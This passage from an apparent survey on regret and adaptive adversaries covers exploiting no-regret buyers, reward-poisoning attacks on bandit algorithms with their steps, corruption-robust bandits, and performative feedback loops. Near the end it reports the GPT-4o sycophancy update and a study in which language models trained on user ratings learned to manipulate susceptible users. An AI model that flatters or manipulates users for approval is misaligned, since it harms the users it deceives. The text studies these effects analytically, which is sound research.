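Low swap regret is not enough to protect a learner whose private information changes from round to round. Braverman and colleagues studied a seller facing a buyer who learns how to bid. In each round, the buyer values the item at 1/4 with probability 1/2, at 1/2 with probability 1/4, and at 1 with probability 1/4. A fixed price of 1/4, 1/2 or 1 earns the seller an average of 1/4 per round, and no other fixed price earns more.

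Suppose the game lasts 1,200 rounds and the buyer runs a separate mean-based learner for each value. The seller allows only two bids, 0 and 1. A buyer who bids 0 gets nothing and pays nothing. A buyer who bids 1 gets the item, for free in the first 600 rounds and at a price of 1 afterwards.

- With a value of 1, the buyer always bids 1, since it never pays more than the item is worth.
- With a value of 1/2, it also bids 1 to the end, because its gains from the free rounds run out only in round 1,200.
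- With a value of 1/4, it loses 3/4 each time it pays, so it has used up its earlier gains by round 800 and then bids 0.

The seller earns 200 in rounds 601 to 800, when the buyer always pays, and another 200 afterwards, when the buyer pays half the time. The total of 400 exceeds the 300 from a fixed price. If the buyer has more bids to choose from, the seller can extract nearly the full value of the items, which is 600 here, without knowing how the buyer's values are distributed. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extended this result to several mean-based buyers.

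For each value separately, the buyer's external regret is zero, and so is its swap regret because it has only two bids. Its mistake shows up only when we compare its behaviour at different values. If the buyer had bid at value 1/2 the way it did at value 1/4, it would have stopped paying after round 800 and kept a surplus of 50. This regret is T/24, which is linear in T.

Braverman and colleagues built an algorithm for the buyer that also has low regret compared with acting as if the buyer's value were lower. Against it, the seller can earn at most the revenue from the best fixed price plus an amount that grows more slowly than $T$. If the underlying learner has regret of order $\sqrt T$, their bound on this extra amount is of order $T^{3/4}$, so the bound per round shrinks more slowly than the learner's regret per round.

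A simpler rule is never to bid more than the item is worth, which costs the buyer nothing in common formats such as first-price auctions. This rules out the scheme with free items, but in the same example the seller can still earn 350 by making the buyer pay its bid and lowering the minimum bid over time.

*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) studies what it calls polytope games, a class that includes games with private information. It defines *profile swap regret* and proves that an algorithm for these games resists manipulation exactly when this regret is sublinear. Efficient algorithms achieve this and are also Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other algorithm does at least as well against every kind of self-interested opponent and better against some.

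### Several learners and outside steering

A group of learners can be exploited even when each one is protected individually. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) considers sellers on an online marketplace whose owner may try to exploit their pricing algorithms. Even if every seller has low swap regret, the owner may gain by changing its strategy over time. Sellers who randomise independently can still end up coordinated, for example by all charging high prices in even rounds and low prices in odd ones. An owner that varies its play can cause patterns like this that no fixed strategy would produce.

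Collina and colleagues constructed algorithms that give every seller low swap regret and together leave the owner no long-run gain from changing its strategy. The sellers don't need to know what the owner wants, but they have to know each other's payoffs and agree to use these algorithms. They also have to compute a Nash equilibrium in every round, meaning a set of strategies in which no seller would gain by changing only its own. This takes impractically long in large games. The paper proves that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithms can combine low external regret with this joint protection in all games.

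An outsider may also want to influence learners for reasons other than exploiting them. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues, 2025) studies a mediator who wants two no-regret players to settle on a particular pair of actions and can give them information or pay them. In some games, information isn't enough, even when combined with payments whose total grows more slowly than T. The mediator then has to keep paying at least a fixed amount per round, and the paper derives a lower bound on that amount. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) considers an opponent who wants to steer a learner without knowing the learner's payoffs, and relates this problem to learning a Stackelberg equilibrium through repeated play.

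## Simulations and laboratory experiments

A regret bound holds for every opponent in a given class, but it often gives little information about how large the regret will be in a particular game. Simulations and experiments can show how quickly a learner usually adapts and which opponents defeat it. Their results may not hold for opponents or game lengths that the researchers didn't try.

### Two learners in five small games

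Poland and Hutter tested two learning algorithms in repeated games with two actions per player. One was a Bayesian planner, which assumes that the opponent's next move depends only on each player's last move. It estimates the probabilities from the game so far, then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward over the next few rounds, usually eight. The other was their experts algorithm, which follows one expert for a block of rounds. It had 16 experts, one for each possible rule for choosing an action based on the last pair of moves.

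Games lasted 20,000 rounds if the experts algorithm took part, and usually 100 if only the faster planner did. If a player randomised, Poland and Hutter ran the game ten times and usually reported the average. In three of the five games, each player either cooperates or defects. The learner's rewards are:

| Game | Both defect | Only the learner defects | Only the learner cooperates | Both cooperate |
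|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Chicken | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The other two were Matching Pennies and Battle of the Sexes, in which a couple wants to spend the evening together but each prefers a different place.

Some of the opponents were harder versions of tit-for-tat. "Two tit-for-tat" starts by defecting and cooperates only after the learner has cooperated twice in a row, and "three tit-for-tat" requires three times in a row. In Chicken, a "stubborn" opponent gives way only after the learner has defected three times in a row. A similar opponent in Battle of the Sexes keeps choosing its own favourite place until the learner has refused to go there three times.

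| Game and opponent | Bayesian planner | Experts algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, two tit-for-tat | Learns to cooperate | Learns to cooperate |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, three tit-for-tat | Keeps defecting | Learns to cooperate |
| Stag Hunt, two tit-for-tat | Cooperates only if it plans nine rounds ahead | Learns to cooperate |
| Stag Hunt, three tit-for-tat | Keeps defecting | Learns to cooperate |
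| Chicken, stubborn opponent | Gives way | Makes the opponent give way |
| Battle of the Sexes, stubborn opponent | Gives way | Makes the opponent give way |

The planner was much faster when it succeeded, since it cooperated with two-tit-for-tat after a few exploratory moves. When it failed, it lost a lot of reward. In Chicken, giving way to the stubborn opponent earns 1 a round, whereas holding out earns nothing for three rounds and then 4 in every round.

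### Why the planner stopped too early

Eight rounds are enough to make cooperation with three tit-for-tat worthwhile. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a learner that cooperates for eight rounds earns nothing in the first three and 3 in each of the other five, or 15 in total, while constant defection earns 8. But the planner isn't given the opponent's rule. Before it has tried cooperating with a defecting opponent, it estimates a 1/2 chance that the opponent will respond by cooperating. One failed attempt lowers this estimate to 1/3 and a second to 1/4, although a third attempt in a row would have worked.

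Poland and Hutter trace the failure to how the planner values exploration. In its calculations, the probability of a plan that brings a benefit only after n cooperative moves shrinks exponentially with n. To compensate, the planner would have to look much further ahead, which takes exponentially more computation. With two actions and two possible replies per round, there are 65,536 possible courses of play over eight rounds and 262,144 over nine.

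The Stag Hunt is harder for the planner because mutual defection already earns 2 points, so the planner loses 2 points instead of 1 each time it tries to cooperate and fails. Poland and Hutter also tried a planner that looked eight or nine rounds ahead in every round. It did worse than one whose lookahead shrank from eight rounds to two and then reset, because a plan that looked good in one round could look bad in the next, when the calculation included one more future round. The planner then abandoned tests it had just begun. Even the better version had to assume that unseen rewards might be very large in order to explore.

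The experts algorithm keeps trying experts at random, so it doesn't have to predict that a test will be worthwhile. Two-round blocks are long enough against tit-for-tat, but three tit-for-tat requires five-round blocks, because after a defection five rounds of cooperation earn 6 points and five rounds of defection earn 5. With the block lengths used in the simulations, five-round blocks begin after about 2,800 rounds. The slower growth in the version of the theorem given earlier would delay them until about round 1.5 million.

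In simulations with 16 experts, the algorithm learned to cooperate within 20,000 rounds. The theorem guarantees nothing at that length unless its constant is tiny, because its expression $n^2T^{-1/10}$ is about 95. These simulations used a faster variant that learns from every block, while the original algorithm learns only from blocks in which it explores at random. In the Stag Hunt, the original took 100,000 rounds to reach the same average level as the variant, and its results varied more.

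Neither algorithm cooperated reliably with other learners. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies of the experts algorithm usually ended up defecting, as did the experts algorithm paired with the planner. In the Stag Hunt, both pairings learned to cooperate in almost half of the runs. Two identical planners always made the same moves in symmetric games, so neither learned how the other would respond to a different move. In Chicken, thorough exploration put the experts algorithm at a disadvantage against the planner. It began by playing almost at random, the planner quickly learned to defect, and the experts algorithm then usually had to give way.

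The fixed opponents in these games all forgive after a few rounds, so the results provide no evidence about environments with irreversible steps. The 2003 paper by de Farias and Megiddo contains no simulations, so it doesn't provide this evidence either.

### Changing the rewards that a learner sees

An opponent can also interfere with the learner's feedback. Suppose a website uses a learning algorithm to find which news articles attract clicks. Each article's clicks come from a fixed distribution, so without interference this is an easy bandit problem. But an attacker sees which article the website showed and whether the visitor clicked, and can change this feedback before the algorithm receives it.

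Jun, Ma and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2018) that an attacker who alters the rewards can make two standard algorithms choose a bad action in nearly every round. Over T rounds, the total change to the rewards is only of order log T.

1. Pick the bad action that the learner should adopt, called the target. Never change its rewards.
2. Whenever the learner takes another action, lower the reward enough to make that action look worse than the target.
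3. The learner now sees what looks like an ordinary bandit problem in which the target is the best action. A good algorithm takes actions that look inferior only about log T times, so the attacker rarely has to do anything.

The attack thus exploits the learner's efficiency, because a learner that spends few rounds on inferior actions also has few chances to find out that the target is one of them. Raising the target's rewards instead would require far more manipulation, because the attacker would have to alter the reward in almost every round once the attack had succeeded.

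Jun and colleagues simulated the attack on two algorithms, each choosing between a good action and a bad one. The first, ε-greedy, usually takes the action with the highest average reward but picks an action at random with probability 1/t in round t. The second, UCB ("upper confidence bound"), adds a bonus to the average of each action it has rarely tried and takes the action with the highest sum.

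| Learner | Rounds | Bad action chosen without attack | Bad action chosen under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 10,000 | 6 | 9,994 |
| UCB | 10,000,000 | 156 | 9,999,998 |

The figures for ε-greedy agree with a simple calculation. In 10,000 rounds the algorithm explores about ten times, and about half of these explorations choose the good action. Those are nearly the only rounds in which the attacker has to change the reward. The bad action's average reward was 0.1 lower per round, so the attack raised the regret from about 0.6 to about 999. UCB took the good action only twice under attack. The attacker doesn't change the first reward of each action, so it had to change only one reward, by a large amount.

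Changes that large may be impossible in practice. The paper's attacks can change a reward by any amount, but a click counter can record only a click or no click. Jun and colleagues note that bounded rewards need a new analysis. The basic idea still works if the target attracts some clicks, because the attacker can then make every other article look worse by deleting all its clicks. If the target gets no clicks, no other article can look worse than it, so the attack fails.

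*Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) describes an attack that works without knowing which algorithm the learner uses. The attacker estimates the true average rewards from the unaltered data and lowers the rewards of non-target actions by the estimated gap plus a safety margin. Liu and Shroff proved that this succeeds with high probability against any algorithm whose regret is of order log T, and that the total change to the rewards is again of order log T. In 100 simulated trials of 100,000 rounds, the attack also worked against Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible average for each action and takes the action with the highest draw. Against UCB, it had to change the rewards by much more in total than the attack Jun and colleagues designed for that algorithm.

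If a website updates its algorithm only at night, an attacker can alter the day's records before the update instead of acting in real time. Liu and Shroff simulated this with five actions and 1,000 rounds of data, choosing the worst action as the target. The attack succeeded in all 1,000 trials against each of three algorithms. The changes amounted to less than 10% of the size of the original rewards for ε-greedy, 5% for Thompson sampling and 2% for UCB (measured by the square root of the sum of squares). A trial counted as a success if the algorithm would choose the target in the next round, so the results don't show how long the effect would last once unaltered data arrived.

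### Whose rewards count?

These results are compatible with EXP3's guarantee, which holds for any losses that the adversary sets before each draw, because the results and the guarantee measure regret on different rewards. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Binjolkar, Camilleri and colleagues, 2021) points out that regret under corruption is measured on the true rewards, whereas in the adversarial setting the adversary's changes count as part of the losses.

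The attack alters the rewards so that the target becomes the best action. The learner chose the target 9,994 times, so it has almost no regret measured by the altered rewards, but its regret measured by the true rewards is 999. The altered rewards are the right measure if the attack changes what the learner really earns, as when a competitor's campaign drives away customers. If the attack changes only the records, as when someone deletes records of real clicks, regret should be measured by the true rewards, and low regret on the recorded data doesn't protect the learner.

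### Corruption budgets

*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018) introduced a model in which the learner can defend itself. The attacker must decide how to change the reward of every action before the learner chooses one. The corruption budget C adds up the largest change in each round, whether or not the learner takes the action concerned:

$$C=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_i\left|\tilde r_t(i)-r_t(i)\right|,$$

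where $r_t(i)$ is the true reward of action i and $\tilde r_t(i)$ the altered one. The attack by Jun and colleagues is expensive by this measure. An attacker that can't see the choice has to prepare a change to the good action in nearly every round, in case the learner takes it, so C grows in proportion to T.

The algorithm in the 2018 paper has regret of order log T without corruption, but its bound under corruption multiplies this by C. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, replaced the product with a sum. With K actions, and with $\Delta_i$ as the gap between the average rewards of action i and the best action, their regret is of order

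$$KC+\sum_{i}\frac{1}{\Delta_i},$$

where the sum covers all actions except the best and the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. The learner doesn't need to know C.

Their algorithm, BARBAR ("Bad Arms get Recourse"), divides the game into epochs, each roughly four times as long as the one before. In each round it picks an action at random, with probabilities that stay fixed for the whole epoch. It mostly takes the actions that did well in the previous epoch, but it also takes every other action some of the time.

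Suppose an epoch lasts 20,000 rounds and the attacker uses a budget of 1,000 in it. The attacker doesn't know when the learner will take a given action, so its changes shift that action's average by at most about 2 × 1,000/20,000 = 0.1. At worst, the learner then chooses an action that is roughly 0.1 worse for the next 80,000 rounds and loses about 8,000, or eight times the budget. After that, the estimates come from new data and most of the damage disappears. An algorithm that permanently discards actions after a few bad results could keep incurring losses for the rest of the game.

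This protection makes BARBAR slow to start. With two actions, a million rounds and a 1% chance of failure, the paper's constants give a first epoch of about 21,000 rounds, during which the algorithm takes both actions equally often. These constants are cautious for the sake of the proof, and smaller ones might work in practice.

No algorithm can avoid regret of order C when an attacker can corrupt the rewards in C rounds. Suppose one of two actions, chosen by a coin toss, always pays 1 and the other always pays 0, but the attacker reports a reward of 0 for both throughout the first C rounds. The learner can't tell the actions apart during these rounds, so its expected regret over them is C/2. Regret is therefore linear whenever C is proportional to T, the total number of rounds. For example, if C is one tenth of T, the expected loss is 50,000 in a game of a million rounds and doubles if the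 game lasts twice as long.

The same limit applies in some problems where the learner actually incurs the altered losses. *Adversarial Bandit Optimization with Globally Bounded Perturbations to Linear Losses* (Cheng, Hatano and Takimoto, 2026) considers actions that are points in a d-dimensional space. The losses are linear functions fixed in advance, plus perturbations that the adversary adds after seeing the action. Regret in this setting is at least of order C, and the paper's algorithm guarantees regret of order $d\sqrt T+d\sqrt{TC}+dC$, up to logarithmic factors.

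### What it costs to resist an attacker who sees the action

If the attacker sees each choice, it can save its budget for the rounds when the learner tests the good action. The learner can force the attacker to use more of its budget by testing more often, but then it loses more when nobody is attacking. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) reports a 2022 theorem that quantifies this trade-off exactly for linear bandits, where an action's average reward is a weighted sum of d features.

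If a learner doesn't know C and guarantees a sublinear regret bound $R_T$ without corruption, an attacker can force linear regret with a budget of order $R_T/d$. For the usual guarantee of order $d\sqrt T$, a budget of order $\sqrt T$ is enough, up to logarithmic factors. A learner that knows C, or an upper bound on it, can still have sublinear regret with that much corruption because it can plan enough tests to outweigh the false data. Overestimating C may make its regret larger than necessary.

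| Attacker | Learner | Budget needed for linear regret |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the action, unlimited change per round | Any with regret of order log T without attack | Order log T |
| Sees the action | Linear bandit learner with regret of order $d\sqrt T$ without attack, C unknown | Order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors |
| Commits before the action | BARBAR with a fixed number of actions, C unknown | Order T |

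The budget in the first row counts only changes to rewards that the learner received, while the last row uses the stricter measure C. Liu and Shroff say their result shows that no robust bandit algorithm is immune to an adaptive online attack. That is fair for the attacker in the first row, but the other rows show how much it depends on what the attacker sees and how little the learner explores. In a real system, separating the component that chooses actions from the one that records rewards could therefore matter as much as the choice of algorithm.

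### Adversaries trained against people

People also learn from rewards, and an adversary can exploit this without seeing their current choice. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan showed this in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Human Decision-Making* (2020). They first trained a neural network to predict volunteers' choices in a task. They then used reinforcement learning to train an adversary against this network, which allowed far more practice games than any volunteer could play. They tested the trained adversary on new participants.

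In the first task, participants repeatedly chose between two options, and the adversary decided before each choice which options would carry a reward. It tried to make people prefer one option, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each over 100 rounds, so it couldn't simply reward one more often. Participants still chose the adversary's preferred option about 70% of the time. The adversary tended to place rewards on that option when people were likely to choose it, and to use up the other option's rewards when people were unlikely to collect them.

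This is an adaptive adversary in the sense used here, but the experiment measured influence instead of regret. Choosing the same option throughout would have earned 25 rewards, whichever option it was. A participant steered to one option on every trial would therefore have done as well as either constant action, so the bias towards that option doesn't measure how much the participants lost.

The second task did measure mistakes. Participants had to press a key for some symbols and hold back for others, and the adversary arranged the order of the symbols. Participants made nearly a quarter more mistakes than when the order was random. In the third task, participants repeatedly invested money with the adversary, which decided how much to return. One version of the adversary aimed to maximise its own earnings and another to equalise the earnings of both sides, and each moved the outcome in the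 intended direction.

An adversary trained against a model therefore remained effective against people it had not encountered in training. But the tasks were short, the stakes were small, and participants had little opportunity to notice the manipulation and change how they learned. The results can't show whether the effect would persist over thousands of rounds.

### Language models as players

Large language models can play the same games if given the rules and the history in words. In *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had several models play ten-round, two-by-two games. GPT-4 did well in games that reward self-interest, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. But if an opponent defected once and cooperated from then on, GPT-4 kept defecting, and so missed the gains that Poland and Hutter's algorithms found against tit-for-tat.

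In Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4 failed to coordinate with an opponent that alternated between the two options. It did better when the researchers asked it to predict the opponent's move before choosing its own. The model could apparently detect the pattern but didn't use it unless prompted. The Bayesian planner failed in a different way, as it had no trouble with alternating opponents.

Differences between models can matter as much as differences between games. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments alongside classic strategies such as tit-for-tat. They also varied the probability that a match would end after each round, which changes how much future cooperation is worth. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's remained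 cooperative even when this put them at a disadvantage, and Anthropic's was the quickest to forgive. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so these results may not describe current systems.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured the regret of language models in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* The models they tested often had low external regret when losses changed over time, but GPT-4 did not behave like a no-regret learner on some simple loss sequences. They also proposed a training method that penalises regret directly. Neither the measurements nor the training method gives a language model a guarantee like that of exponential weights, whose bound follows from its update rule.

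Short games also make linear regret hard to detect. With two actions and 25 rounds, the regret bound for exponential weights is about 2.9. A learner that loses an extra 0.1 in every round has linear regret, but after 25 rounds its regret would be only 2.5, which is within the bound. After 10,000 rounds, its regret would be 1,000, against a bound of about 59.

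## Feedback loops in deployed learning systems

Many deployed systems learn from data that their own decisions have influenced. A bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes the customer more likely to default. Other predictions cause their own errors. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) gives the example of traffic forecasts, which can send drivers to a clear road and congest it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) formalizes such feedback loops as a learning problem closer to engineering practice than a game against an adversary.

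### Stable models and optimal models

Let θ stand for a model's parameters and $\mathcal D(\theta)$ for the distribution of the data that appear once the model is in use. If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the loss of model θ on a data point z, the model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data it brings about:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that the stable model itself brings about:

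$$\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}\in\arg\min_{\theta'}\ \mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta_{\mathrm{PS}})}\,\ell(z;\theta').$$

Engineers usually deal with changing data by retraining. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a cycle in which they optimise a model, deploying it shifts the data, and they have to optimise again. The cycle ends when they reach a stable model, which stays the same when retrained on fresh data but is not necessarily a good model.

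Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, give an example with one parameter in which the only stable model is the worst one available. Imagine a video site that chooses what share θ of its feed to give to cookery, from 0 to 1. Viewers' interest in cookery depends on how much of it they see, so that z = 0.75θ. The site's loss is

$$\ell(z;\theta)=-\theta z+\tfrac12\theta^2,$$

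where the first term is what viewers gain from the cookery videos and the second is the cost of crowding out other videos. To retrain, the site measures the current interest z and chooses the best share for it, which is θ = z. Each retraining therefore cuts the share by a quarter.

| Round | Share of cookery | Interest | Loss | Best share for this interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
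| 2 | 0.75 | 0.563 | −0.141 | 0.563 |
| 3 | 0.563 | 0.422 | −0.079 | 0.422 |
| 10 | 0.075 | 0.056 | −0.001 | 0.056 |

The share falls towards 0, where nobody is interested in cookery and the site has no reason to show any. The loss there is 0, while keeping the share at 1 would have given a loss of −0.25 in every round. After 1,000 rounds, retraining has a regret of 249.4.

The result depends on how strongly viewers respond. If the factor were below 0.5 instead of 0.75, a share of 0 would be both stable and optimal. If it were above 1, retraining from any positive share would raise the share to 1, which would then be optimal. Retraining leads to the worst point only when the factor is between 0.5 and 1.

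Linear regret can also be very small. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a model predicts a yes-or-no outcome from one feature, and the outcome's probability moves slightly towards the prediction. With their parameters set to μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the stable model has an average squared error of 0.2006 and the optimal model 0.2000. The difference adds up to about 617 over a million rounds. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that stable and optimal models lie close together if the data respond only weakly to the model and the loss is well behaved.

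Stability corresponds to low external regret, and optimality to low policy regret. Suppose viewers take one round to respond, so their interest depends on the previous round's share. The site then faces an adaptive adversary with memory 1. If it keeps the share at 0, its external regret is zero, because showing cookery to viewers with no interest in it would have raised the loss in any single round. But its policy regret grows by 0.25 a round. This failure comes from retraining, not from an impossibility like the one in Arora and colleagues' Theorem 1, since a site that held each of several shares for a few rounds would discover that 1 is the best.

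### Sublinear regret when responses are smooth

Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, developed an algorithm that does this kind of search systematically. They measure its performative regret, the total gap between the performative risks of the deployed models and that of the optimal one. Their guarantee requires similar models to bring about similar data:

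$$W(\mathcal D(\theta),\mathcal D(\theta'))\le\varepsilon\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert.$$

Here W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the data would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. The loss must also change by at most $L_z$ times the change in the data point. Under these two conditions, the algorithm can use data collected under one model θ to estimate the performative risk of any other model θ′ to within $L_z\varepsilon\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$, apart from sampling error.

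1. Pick models spread across the range still under consideration, and deploy each for a block of rounds.
2. From the data, calculate the lowest and highest performative risk that every other model could have.
3. Discard any model whose lowest possible risk is above another model's highest possible risk. Then repeat with closer spacing and longer blocks.

In the cookery example, $L_z\varepsilon$ is 0.75. Data collected at a share of 0 show no interest, and a share of 1 would have a loss of 0.5 on those data, so retraining rejects it. The algorithm allows for the loss to be up to 0.75 lower once viewers have responded. The loss could therefore be as low as −0.25, so the algorithm can't discard a share of 1 and tests that share or one close to it.

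The regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt T+T^{\frac{d+1}{d+2}}(L_z\varepsilon)^{\frac{d}{d+2}},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The *zooming dimension* d is at most the number of parameters and is smaller if few models are nearly optimal. With $L_z\varepsilon=1$ and a million rounds, the second term is 10,000 for d = 1 but about 316,000 for d = 10. The general guarantee is therefore of little use for models with many parameters. Jagadeesan and colleagues obtain a rate of order $\sqrt T$ if the model's parameters shift the data linearly.

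Smoothness rules out sudden jumps, such as when a group of applicants all change their behaviour once a cut-off passes a certain score. The framework also assumes that a model produces the same data no matter when the learner deploys it. This excludes viewers who take weeks to change their habits and damage that a later model can't undo. The sublinear bound therefore doesn't conflict with Theorem 1.

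### Rankings and recommendations

Field studies may show that a system changes what people do, and may also show that their responses change what it does next. These findings do not establish linear regret, which requires a fixed alternative that would have kept doing better by a roughly constant amount per round.

Rankings affect what people click on. *Performative Power* (2022) draws on an observational study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam, in which moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first increased clicks per impression by 21%, from 0.0233 to 0.0281. In *An engine not a camera* (2024), Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt describe a randomised experiment on search results, for which they built a browser extension that rearranges the results in the background and records the effect on clicks. Both studies measure how users respond to a ranking, but not how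 a search engine then learns from their clicks.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a feedback loop on a short-video platform that wanted to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform gave a temporary ranking boost to videos in which celebrities encouraged viewers to rest, but only for a randomly chosen group of users. During the campaign week, this group's late-night use was 14.75% higher than the control group's, and its overall use was 2.18% higher. The increase lasted for several weeks after the boost ended.

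Luo and colleagues attribute this to what the recommender learned. It had rarely shown celebrity videos to some users who would have liked them, they argue, so it had too little data to correct its mistake. When the campaign showed these users such videos, they watched, and the recommender then showed them more related ones. Random assignment establishes the effect on use but not this explanation, since viewers may also have formed a habit. The platform's logs support the explanation, because they show that the content of the feeds shifted too.

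If the explanation is right, the old recommender was stuck in much the same way as the cookery site, except that the demand already existed. But the 2.18% is not an estimate of regret, because the campaign wasn't a fixed policy that the platform could have followed from the start, and two months of data can't show whether the gap would have stayed constant. The sign of the gap also depends on the platform's aim, since the campaign helped if the aim was more viewing but hurt if it was less late-night viewing.

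### Predictive policing

Police forces use software to predict where crime will occur, and the predictions affect where officers patrol and therefore where they record crime. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2017) analyses this loop mathematically. Suppose a patrol records an incident on 20% of its visits to district A and 10% of its visits to district B. The software sends each patrol to a district with probability proportional to the number of incidents recorded there so far. District A gets more visits, which produce more records, until almost all patrols go there.

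Ensign and colleagues propose changing the records that go into the software. One way is to weight each incident by the probability that the patrol would have gone to the other district. Records from a heavily patrolled district then count for less, and A's share of patrols settles at two thirds, in line with its share of the crime. Crimes that residents report also weaken the loop but don't remove it.

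Whether the loop causes regret depends on the loss. If the aim is to record as many incidents as possible, sending every patrol to A is best, and the average regret goes to zero. If the aim is to match patrols to crime, A's share ends up too high by a third every day, so the regret grows linearly.

These results are about a model. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*, came closer to practice by running a published policing algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, but this was also a simulation. Neither work compared patrols or crime in a city that used the software with what would have happened there under another policy.

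### Language models and user approval

Developers of chatbots can train them on users' ratings, which rewards the models for pleasing users even when this does not help them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more flattering, and began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reported that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it.

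The update did well on a measured reward but badly by the developer's own standards. This is a problem with the choice of loss, similar to the one that arises when an attacker alters a learner's recorded rewards. The case doesn't establish a full feedback loop, because OpenAI's account doesn't show that the flattering model changed users' later ratings and that those ratings then shaped another model. Three days is also too short to estimate how regret grows.

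Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained language models on ratings from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate users to get better ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with the others. These results show that such training can produce manipulation, but not how often it does so with real users.

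### Money launderers who respond late

Criminals who adapt to enforcement are a close practical match for an adaptive adversary. In *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate*, a regulator uses information from several banks to find and freeze suspicious accounts. Money launderers see which accounts it froze and respond by splitting transfers, changing routes or opening new accounts. The paper assumes that they respond only δ periods after an intervention, and argues that this bounds their effective memory. It then claims that external regret is at most of order

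$$\sqrt{T|\mathcal A|\log|\mathcal A|}+\delta T(1-\gamma)^2,$$

where $\mathcal A$ is the set of the launderers' possible adaptations and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that a signal keeps with each period that passes.

The argument doesn't hold as it stands, because a delay limits how recent the launderers' information is but not how far back they remember. The adversary of Theorem 1 could wait three rounds before reacting to the learner's first action and still force a policy regret of 498.5 in a game with two actions and 1,000 rounds. A bound on external regret, however, needs no limit on the adversary's memory, as EXP3's guarantee shows.

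The second term of the bound is also linear in T for any fixed γ. With the paper's estimates of δ = 2.8 and γ = 0.87, it is about 0.047T. The paper's conclusion nevertheless describes the regret as sublinear when γ is close to 1. That would require γ to approach 1 as T grows. For example, if 1 − γ were $T^{-1/4}$, the term would be $\delta\sqrt T$.

The proof also never connects its analysis to external regret. It considers the transactions that would have occurred if the launderers had never adapted, and it compares the regulator with the best policy for each period separately. It also bounds the harm from adaptation by how much adaptation changes the regulator's decisions, but launderers can avoid detection by splitting a transfer into amounts too small to attract attention, even if the regulator's rule stays the same.

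In a simulation with synthetic transactions, adaptation by money launderers reduced a measure of detection quality by 1.2% under the proposed method and by 13.7% under a fixed threshold. The simulation covered only two days, which is too few to show how regret grows.

A true limit on memory would repair the theory, because mini-batching would then give sublinear policy regret. It would be hard to justify here, though. Launderers can keep records, and the paper's own model of intervention removes a frozen account from the network for good. (The paper's main result, on how to get banks to report honestly, doesn't rely on the regret bound.)

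### Why records don't reveal policy regret

A company can't determine its policy regret from its records, because they contain no responses to policies it never followed. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) notes the same difficulty in performative prediction, where the learner has to extrapolate to data that would have appeared under models it didn't deploy.

Randomised decisions are less useful for estimating policy regret than external regret. If a website tosses a coin each day to show each user layout A or B, analysts can reweight the records, much as EXP3 does, to estimate how either layout would have done on a given day, which is enough for external regret. For policy regret over 30 days, they need users who happened to see the same layout every day. The probability that a given user saw only layout B is about one in a billion, so even a site with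 a million users would almost certainly have no such user.

### What deployment experiments can recover

The solution is to randomise once and keep each user under the same policy. Large platforms can do this. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes an experiment that randomly assigned Netflix users to eight groups of about a million each for five weeks and showed each group more titles of a particular kind. Suppose a similar experiment ran for 35 days, and the average loss per user was 0.02 a day lower in a group under a fixed policy y than in a group served by the learner. The learner's policy regret for that period would then be at least about 0.7 per user, because another fixed policy might have done even better than y.

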